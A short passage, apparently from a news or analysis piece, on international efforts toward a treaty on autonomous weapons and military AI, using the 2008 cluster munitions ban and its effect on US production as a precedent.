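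The other sponsors have carried on, with Austria leading on the resolutions about autonomous weapons and the Netherlands and South Korea on those about military AI. Several close American allies support a treaty. Supporters could conclude one without the large military powers, and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions gives some idea of what it would achieve. The United States never joined that treaty, but Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political opposition. In 2023 the United States sent cluster shells from its old stocks to Ukraine, which was running short of ammunition.
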